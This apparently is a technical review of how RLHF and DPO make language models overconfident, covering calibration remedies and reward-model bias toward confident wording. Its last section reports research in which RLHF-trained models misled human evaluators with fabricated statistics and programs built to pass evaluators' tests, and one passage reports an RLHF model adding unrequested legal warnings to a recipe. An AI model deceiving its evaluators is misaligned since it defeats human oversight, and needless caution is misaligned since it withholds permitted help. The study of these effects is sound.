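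Real rewards do not follow this formula exactly, but they may tend in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers. Collecting more comparisons would not remove such a tendency, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include it.

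The equivalence is most direct for one-token answers, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, the formula sharpens the probability of the whole answer. Lowering the temperature at each token gives a different distribution, because it ignores how the probability of the rest of the answer depends on the token chosen.

### From reward to DPO, and the runaway margin

DPO aims at the same optimum without training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

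$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

*Z* is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and *Z* cancels in the subtraction. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the difference is βΔ, where Δ is the margin introduced earlier, the shift of probability from *l* towards *w* relative to the reference model. The probability that raters prefer *w* is then σ(βΔ), and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over the comparisons. It looks like a proper scoring rule, and in a sense it is one: it trains the model to predict how often raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose a share *q* of raters prefer *w*. The expected loss is

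$$-q\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which is smallest when σ(βΔ) = *q*, or βΔ = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). With *q* = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the best Δ is 2.8. Training should then multiply the odds by 16 and stop.

But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so the observed share of raters who prefer the chosen answer is 100% even if the true share is 80%. At *q* = 1, the best Δ is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimum then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however large β makes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A few more labels per pair would only partly help. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, three raters chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In the Olmo 3 pairs that match a strong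 model's answer with a weak one's, the label is fixed by design, so the observed share is always 100%.

The analysis assumes that the probabilities for each prompt can vary separately, and Azar and colleagues test it on small problems with only a few possible answers. A language model, however, uses the same weights for every pair. If raters choose a confident answer over a hedged one in 80% of similar pairs, training on the other 20% partly counteracts the shift towards confidence, much as mixed labels on a single pair would. Developers also stop training long before the model reaches the limit that the analysis describes. The argument explains why DPO has no natural stopping point, but it does not predict how confident a given model will become.

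According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less exposed to this problem because its separate reward model fits the preference labels imperfectly. Fitting one-sided labels exactly would require infinite rewards. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and its rewards stay moderate, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the language model moves from the reference model. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

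Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces the logarithm with a squared error:

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Under IPO, a pair that has passed the target pulls the model back. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which it considers too high where raters barely have a preference and too low where they clearly do. The target is finite but can still be very large. With β = 0.5, reaching it multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 2.7, which turns a 60/40 split into 80/20. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 148, and 60% becomes 99.6%. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the DPO margin for a purpose similar to that of IPO's target.

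Even with unlimited mixed labels, DPO matches RLHF only if the model is flexible enough to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example where the model is not flexible enough, and DPO lowers the expected reward even though RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised it. Whether this happens depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, and that frequency is unrelated to which answer is better.

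### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues coined the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, uses the term more broadly, for any case in which a model favours one answer over another more strongly than people do. Under this broader definition, a model has collapsed if it chooses apples over oranges 90% of the time when 70% of people prefer apples.

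The RLHF optimum shows two sources of collapse. The figures below give the final probability of an answer whose reward is higher by 1, so that 73% of raters prefer it:

| Original probability | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The trained model matches the raters only when β is 1 and the reference model has no preference. A smaller β exaggerates the reward, and a reference model that already favours the answer increases the trained model's preference for it further. Xiao and colleagues focus on this second effect, which remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The reference model's preference can also work against the majority, as in the top left cell, where the trained model favours the answer less strongly than the raters do.

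Reference models strongly favour one answer over another when the answers are long. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and found that the relative probability of one of them was usually close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that length is the cause. If each token has a probability of about one half, an answer ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. Much of this apparent collapse may therefore come from wording and length, and be weak evidence of how firmly the model holds any particular claim.

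Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many answers. Maximising the expected value of *r*(*y*) − ln π(*y*) gives probabilities proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)), which reproduce the Bradley–Terry preferences exactly. This reward also encourages nonsense if it is applied to all possible texts, so they use it only for texts that are plausible under the reference model and keep the usual penalty for the rest. At β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B. At β = 0.1, the divergence for Llama fell less, from 1.53 to between 1.33 and 1.40, and the average answer grew from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256.

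A model can match its raters' preferences and still be miscalibrated. If 70% of raters prefer a false answer, a model that matches them gives a 70% probability to an answer that is wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not measure calibration. The later paper proposes that a model that has learned to concentrate probability on one of two answers also concentrates it on one of the four letters in a multiple-choice question. It reports overconfidence on such questions, but doesn't test whether the models that collapsed most on preference pairs were also the most overconfident.

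It is unclear whether Vicuna 7B, one of the paper's four models, was trained with RLHF. The paper lists it as RLHF-trained and reports an ECE of 0.142 for it. The appendix repeats that all four models went through RLHF or DPO, but its entry for Vicuna mentions only fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If that was Vicuna's only post-training, SFT alone produced about as much calibration error in Vicuna as Olmo 2 7B had after DPO.

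### What one temperature can repair

If preference optimisation only lowered the temperature, raising it again would restore the original probabilities exactly. Temperature scaling therefore partly tests whether this is all that preference optimisation does, and it is also a repair that takes little compute.

Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick version of this test on an RLHF model from their own series. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three evaluations. If training had turned a 60/40 split into 73/27 and an 80/20 split into 97/3, this temperature would restore the original splits. The most informative result is that the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, because temperatures fitted separately could hide large differences between tasks. They also recall that, in an earlier test of gender bias, RLHF models scored similarly to a base model at a lower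 temperature. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

Success in this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy. A temperature can therefore lower ECE even if training increased confidence far more on some questions than on others. Suppose training raised confidence from 70% to 95% on two-option trivia questions and left it at 70% on arithmetic. A temperature of about 3.5 would correct the confidence on trivia, but it would also lower confidence on arithmetic to 56%. A temperature between 1 and 3.5 would leave the model overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, and a test that mixed the two could miss part of the error.

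Temperature also cannot change which answer is most probable. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compared base and chat models on prompts whose numbers determine how likely each continuation should be. In the chat models, the top token's probability was on average 43% above the calibrated value, which is consistent with sharpening. But the base and chat versions had the same top token in only 48% of cases. In the other 52%, no temperature could recover the base model's probabilities from the chat model's.

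*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* gives a broader test with four chat models. Its researchers fitted one temperature per model on questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), then tested it on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that played no part in the fitting. They compared it with their own method, *calibration-aware fine-tuning*:

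| ECE of the top answer | Same sources: before → temperature | Same sources: fine-tuning | ARC: before → temperature | ARC: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.099 | 0.042 |

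On familiar sources, a single temperature removed between 40% and 60% of the error, so uniform sharpening can account for a good part of the overconfidence in these models, but probably not all of it. On ARC, the temperature removed 74% of the error in Vicuna but only 12% in Olmo 2.

The Olmo result is less reliable than it looks because it changes with the number of bins used to calculate ECE. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with 14 bins instead of 10, temperature scaling reduced Olmo 2's ECE on ARC to 0.027. The ECE before correction was also lower, at 0.091 instead of 0.133. Such a large change is odd, because if a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, however many bins there are. With 14 bins, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning in three of the eight comparisons.

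The researchers deliberately picked four models with poor calibration. They left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. That result makes it hard to accept their description of the problem as universal.

### Fine-tuning after preference optimisation

The simpler version of calibration-aware fine-tuning is ordinary SFT. The researchers trained each chat model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions for five passes, using a low-rank adapter and a loss computed only on the correct letter. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. ECE on familiar sources fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. Chat quality stayed about the same, with GPT-4 preferring the fine-tuned models' answers to the originals 46% to 62% of the time.

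This agrees with the evidence from SFT on single applications, where a proper loss and realistic examples also corrected the probabilities of labels. The training may have taught the model afresh how much probability to put on a letter, without reversing preference collapse. The paper's main text attributes the result to new knowledge of the subject, but its appendix describes the model as learning patterns rather than knowledge. The small gains in accuracy fit the appendix's explanation better.

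On familiar sources, fine-tuning did worse than temperature scaling on at least one measure, *classwise ECE*, which checks the probability of every option instead of only the top one. Temperature scaling had the lower classwise ECE in all four models, at 0.034 to 0.049 against 0.058 to 0.080 for fine-tuning.

The paper uses a hypothetical target, the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero, to explain when calibration is possible without a loss of accuracy. Models less accurate than the target are in the *calibratable regime*, where training can in principle remove all calibration error without reducing accuracy. More accurate models are in the *non-calibratable regime*, where some calibration error must remain. For example, if the target had an accuracy of 60%, a model with 70% accuracy could not be perfectly calibrated. The paper also gives bounds on how far a model's option probabilities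 must lie from the target's, and these bounds grow with the difference in accuracy.

The boundary follows from the definition, because any perfectly calibrated model with higher accuracy would have been the target instead. Its position is unknown, and the paper leaves the question open. The boundary may not be a hard limit, because a model could keep all its answers and report its overall accuracy as its confidence in each one. Its ECE would then be zero, like that of the model that reported 65% for every answer. The trade-off is better understood as something that happens in a particular kind of training.

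That training is the second version of the method, which also includes the loss on the question's words. It raised accuracy on familiar sources from 62% to 83% for Tülu 3 8B, and to 90% without any calibration penalty. Gains this large from 3,000 questions are suspicious, especially because accuracy on ARC rose by only 2 points. Overlap between the training and test questions would explain them, though nothing in the paper establishes it.

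To restrain the overconfidence that comes with this training, the researchers alternate between two steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's top confidence, and calculate the accuracy in each bin.
2. Train the model on the correct answers, with a penalty for departing from target probabilities in which the top option gets the accuracy of its bin. The other options share the rest and keep their order.

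If the model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with more than 90% confidence, the target for the top option in that bin is 70%. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The results for Tülu 3 8B show how awkward the balance is:

| Weight of the penalty (λ) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.154 |
| 1 (the recommended value) | 83.4% | 0.090 |
| 1.8 | 43.7% | 0.018 |
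| Penalty alone | 24.8% | 0.000 |

At the recommended weight, the penalty lowered accuracy by 6 points and did not change the ECE. Olmo 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Only Vicuna became clearly better calibrated, with its ECE falling from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. With the penalty alone, the model guesses at random and reports 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. The case for calibration-aware fine-tuning therefore rests on the plain version.

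### The base model as a guide

Temperature scaling and fine-tuning both need questions with known answers, which are expensive to obtain in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's confidence instead of known answers. If the base model is calibrated, a temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities close to the base model's should calibrate the chat model too.

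This idea overcorrects when applied to all questions. Suppose that on a question with two options the base model gives A 40% and B 60%, while the chat model gives A 90%. Raising the temperature brings the chat model's confidence in A down towards 50%, but never below it. The fit to 40% keeps improving as the temperature rises, so the best temperature for this question is infinite. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options whenever the base model gives the chat model's answer less than an even share. With more than two options, that condition is not sufficient, because the best temperature can be finite if the base model's favourite is a close second in the chat model. Overcorrection is still a problem in practice, as the fitted temperature rose to very high values when Luo and colleagues used only questions on which the two models disagreed.

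The comparison also stops making sense when the two models disagree, because the base model's confidence describes the chance that its own answer is right. The chat model has given a different answer, which is more often right if post-training has improved the model. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option, a method they call *disagreement-aware confidence alignment* (DACA). On a two-option question where the base model gives the shared choice 70% and the chat model gives it 95%, the best temperature is about 3.5.

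On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%, and that of Llama 3 70B from 12.9% to 7.8%. Temperature scaling with answer keys lowered them to 9.7% and 8.4%. DACA did slightly better because each subject's validation set is small. A temperature fitted to so few right and wrong answers is noisy, whereas the base model provides a full set of probabilities for every question.

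Luo and colleagues also applied the method to successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, using MedMCQA:

| Training so far | ECE before | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% |

Well over half of the final calibration error was already there after SFT. DPO added about 10 points and RLVR almost none, so preference optimisation explains only part of this model's overconfidence. A single temperature removed between two thirds and four fifths of the error at every stage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that one temperature for a mixture of three datasets removed only 42% of the error in a model from the same family. The two papers fitted their temperatures differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sharpening is fairly uniform within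 a subject and less so across subjects.

The guide can be a base model other than the one the chat model was trained from, which is useful because companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial models. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, DACA lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%. With two smaller base models as guides, it fell to 7.8% and 8.0%.

Fitting only on questions where the two models agree introduces its own bias, because agreement from a second, more capable model is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the base model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. If the chat model agrees with 55 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, 79% of the shared answers are right, but the base model's confidence in them is still 60%. Fitting the chat model's confidence to that 60% would make it underconfident on these questions.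 The fit also leaves out the questions where the models disagree, so the chat model's confidence on those goes unchecked.

For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues apply the same procedure to P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the options. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0% to 5.2%. The correction changes only the probability that a program reads from the model. The chat model still writes the same answer in the same tone. A user therefore benefits only if the application displays the corrected number or uses it to decide when to withhold an answer.

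## Raters and reward models that favour confident answers

At the optimum of RLHF, the probability of an answer grows exponentially with its reward, so even a slight preference for confident wording can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare the same answer with and without a hedge, and 60% prefer the unhedged version. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the unhedged version's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the unhedged version by about 58. A model that hedged half the time before training would hedge less than 2% of the time afterward, whether or not its answers were right.

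For raters to make a language model express more confidence, they must prefer confident wording, the reward model must learn that preference, and the language model must learn it from the reward. Researchers have tested each step separately, and the evidence is stronger for reward models than for human raters.

### What raters reward

Tone affects how many errors people notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the quality of 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and rated how assertive they were. As a more careful standard, the researchers also checked 300 outputs for each type of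 error themselves, though they acknowledge that their own ratings may be biased.

Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with the default tone, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors.

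Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't prove that raters reward the tone itself. The cautious instruction also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which could make an answer less useful. Given this instruction and asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, which would give a rater good reason to mark the answer down regardless of its tone.

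In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and another group rated overall quality. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded more for inventing an answer than for declining. However, a model should be able to attempt most of the tasks, so the raters had few chances to reward a justified "I don't know".

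*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) recommends making annotators aware of biases against uncertainty and adding more expressions of doubt, and more representative ones, to RLHF datasets. The second measure probably depends on the first, because if raters nearly always rejected hedged answers, adding more such answers would only strengthen the reward model's bias.

Raters can also reward hedging. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. Instructions to raters might therefore offset or even reverse a preference for confident answers, but OpenAI didn't test this by comparing different instructions.

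RLHF can also make models cautious in ways that have little to do with how likely their answers are to be correct. When asked for a sloe gin recipe with no instruction about tone, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, warned that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients.

At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive overall than those of Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hosking and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The comparison is weak evidence about RLHF because the two models differ in many other ways, but it does show that an answer can get a high rating without a very assertive tone.

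### What reward models learn

Reward models can be tested more cleanly than people, because a researcher can change the expressed confidence and leave the rest of the answer untouched. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, did this with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. There were four test conditions:

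| Answers compared | Which answer got the higher reward |
|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected answer, without confidence scores | Usually the preferred answer |
| Preferred answer with low confidence, rejected answer with high confidence | The rejected answer, much more often than without scores |
| Preferred answer with high confidence, same answer with low confidence | Consistently the high-confidence version |
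| Rejected answer with high confidence, same answer with low confidence | Consistently the high-confidence version |

The third result is desirable if the preferred answer is right. The fourth is the clearest sign of bias, because the text is identical and the reward model should not favour high confidence in a poor answer. Every reward model in the study had the bias, to varying degrees. These included Tulu 2 7B after DPO, which can serve as a reward model because DPO defines a reward implicitly. Removing the instruction that asked for a score weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

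Rejected answers are not necessarily wrong, however. One in the dataset explains how to clean and polish a car and contains no obvious mistake, so high confidence in it could be justified. The source of the bias is also unclear. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else. They may have learned that raters like assertive prose, or may associate a high mark out of ten with quality.

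In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score verbal hedges, comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". One of the models led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The questions had known answers and came from MMLU, PlausibleQA (questions with plausible wrong answers), BIG-Bench and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

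On average, hedging a right answer made it 22.6 percentage points less likely to score above a wrong one. The leading reward model, Skywork's version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored a hedged right answer to a GSM8K problem above a direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time. It therefore rewarded confident wording more than correctness, at least on these problems.

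The one clear exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored hedged wrong answers above direct wrong ones 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. When it could identify the right answer, it scored the direct version of that answer above the hedged one 85% of the time, but only 24% of the time when it couldn't. This is close to ideal, so a reward model can learn to favour hedging where doubt is appropriate. On GSM8K, however, the same model favoured hedged wrong answers only 5.6% of the time.

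### From the reward to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested whether language models acquire the bias by comparing two publicly available models before and after preference optimisation. One was a version of Llama 3 8B trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF), and the other was Tulu 2 7B, trained with DPO. Both answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the ratings were spread over the scale before preference optimisation and clustered near the top afterwards. The same happened on five other datasets.

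The researchers then ran PPO themselves on about 20,000 prompts, starting from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In one run, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In another, they added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the ordinary, biased reward model. The last two rows below give results for their two remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C:

| Llama 3 8B, answering without written reasoning | CommonsenseQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
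|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 71.8% / 0.208 / 0.589 | 41.1% / 0.461 / 0.551 |
| PPO | 76.4% / 0.173 / 0.582 | 46.5% / 0.425 / 0.544 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% / 0.222 / 0.511 | 44.1% / 0.548 / 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% / 0.121 / 0.557 | 47.0% / 0.399 / 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% / 0.046 / 0.584 | 44.6% / 0.349 / 0.486 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of their twelve comparisons (six datasets, with and without written reasoning). For Mistral 7B, the changes in ECE were mostly small and went in both directions.

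Llama's ECE fell because its accuracy rose more than its confidence did. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 93% after SFT, about 94% after ordinary PPO, and 99.7% when the training prompts included confidence requests. The AUROC also fell almost to chance, as expected of a model that writes "10" after nearly every answer.

The PPO run whose prompts asked for a confidence score is the most direct evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident. Ordinary PPO had little effect on stated confidence because its prompts never asked for a score, so the reward could influence the score only indirectly. Asking for scores during training had a weaker effect on Mistral 7B, possibly because the researchers trained it with a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty.

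### Correcting the reward

PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers took about 2,500 preference pairs from each of twelve datasets, choosing pairs with a large difference in quality where the data allowed it. They attached a high and a low confidence score to each answer and fine-tuned the existing reward model with the loss

$$L = -\ln\sigma\bigl(R(w,\text{high}) - R(w,\text{low})\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(R(l,\text{low}) - R(l,\text{high})\bigr).$$

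*R*(*w*, high) is the reward for the preferred answer with high confidence, and *R*(*l*, low) is the reward for the rejected answer with low confidence. The loss falls as the reward model learns to favour high confidence in preferred answers and low confidence in rejected ones. After this training, the reward model for Llama 3 8B gave rejected answers a higher reward with low confidence than with high confidence.

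PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its output during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward *r̂* for the remaining text, and calculates

$$r = \hat r + k\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where *r̄* is a running average of recent rewards, *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *k* is a constant, set to 2. Suppose the average reward is 2. An answer with a reward of 3 then gets 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. An answer with a reward of 1 gets 0.2 with 90% confidence and 1.6 with 20%.

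Under this adjustment, the reward changes linearly with *s*, so a model does best to state 100% if it expects an above-average answer and 0% if it expects a below-average one, never an intermediate value such as 70%. The adjustment is therefore not a proper scoring rule. Models don't learn the value of intermediate confidence from PPO-M either, because its training scores are all between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10. The KL penalty and the short training run may explain why the models don't go to these extremes.

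Neither method needs answer keys, so both are easy to add to ordinary RLHF. But this also means they measure quality by what raters like. If raters prefer an assertive wrong answer to a hesitant right one, both methods will train the model to state high confidence in the wrong answer.

When Llama 3 8B answered without written reasoning, PPO-M and PPO-C both gave it a lower ECE than ordinary PPO on all six datasets. PPO-M improved AUROC on only three of them and PPO-C on four, although Leng and colleagues report consistent improvement. AUROC after either remedy was between 0.49 and 0.61, so stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. The remedies mainly lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike, and sometimes not by enough. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model solved about 10% of the problems without written reasoning, but its average stated confidence was about 91%.

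The corrections had little effect on general chat quality. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 2 reduced the ECE of PPO-C on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 to 7.87.

A version for DPO looks more promising. *Calibrated DPO* adds the two terms of the PPO-M loss to the ordinary DPO loss, with the implicit reward in place of *R*. Leng and colleagues applied it to a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO, and the AUROC rose in all twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it rose from 0.53 to 0.72, while the ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs also lowered the ECE in most tests, so some of the benefit came from the additional preference data. But the larger gains in AUROC suggest that the model learned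 something about which of its answers were good.

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They average the model's final-layer activations for hedged answers, subtract the average for direct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p** that represents hedging. For every new answer, they then remove this direction from the activation **h** before the model calculates its reward:

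$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With α = 1, the part of the activation that lies along **p** disappears completely, and the reward can no longer depend on it. This almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging:

| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the right answer is hedged (four datasets) | Hedged wrong answer scores above direct wrong answer (MMLU) |
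|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 37.6% → 48.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 2.9% → 82.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 6.1% → 69.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 28.3% → 80.4% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 2.4% → 47.1% |

After the correction, a reward model still scored the direct version higher 56% to 77% of the time when it identified the right answer, depending on the model and dataset, but usually scored the hedged version higher when it didn't. The strong penalty for hedging had apparently hidden a weaker but useful signal of the reward model's own uncertainty. The correction had little effect on RewardBench2 accuracy, which changed by less than one point in the four newer models and fell by two points in DeBERTa.

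A second test shows that removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues labelled answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and measured the correlation between the level that earned the highest reward and whether the reward model had identified the right answer. Removing the corresponding directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen3 8B. In Skywork Llama 3.1 8B, which started with the highest correlation (0.35), complete removal reduced it to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose a suitable strength for each reward model.

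Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether such a model would hedge in the right places. Their main test also used only one hedging phrase, and a model might learn other ways to sound confident that the correction doesn't cover.

### More convincing arguments for wrong answers

A reader's trust in an answer depends on its supporting argument as well as its hedges and confidence scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to detect. In the first task, a version of Llama 2 7B answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to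 inspect and test each one.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. For 250 questions per task, they judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

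| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the increase in approval did not reflect more correct answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which rules out the explanation that the later model's errors were on harder questions. In the first row, the evaluators did worse after RLHF than if they had tossed a coin. Since their error rate rose much more than their approval rate, they must also have rejected more right answers, about five more in every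 hundred outputs. In that case, RLHF made answers more persuasive overall and also made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Lack of effort does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, had a higher error rate after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

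After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with more plausible fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. One answer about the economics of open-access publishing included invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

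The programming result is weaker evidence about human preferences, because the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem rather than for a person's reaction to its text. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests, and it agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as well as they agreed with one another. The time limits also matter, because three minutes is very little for a passage of that length. Evaluators would probably do better with more time, but the raters who produce preference data may be in a hurry too.

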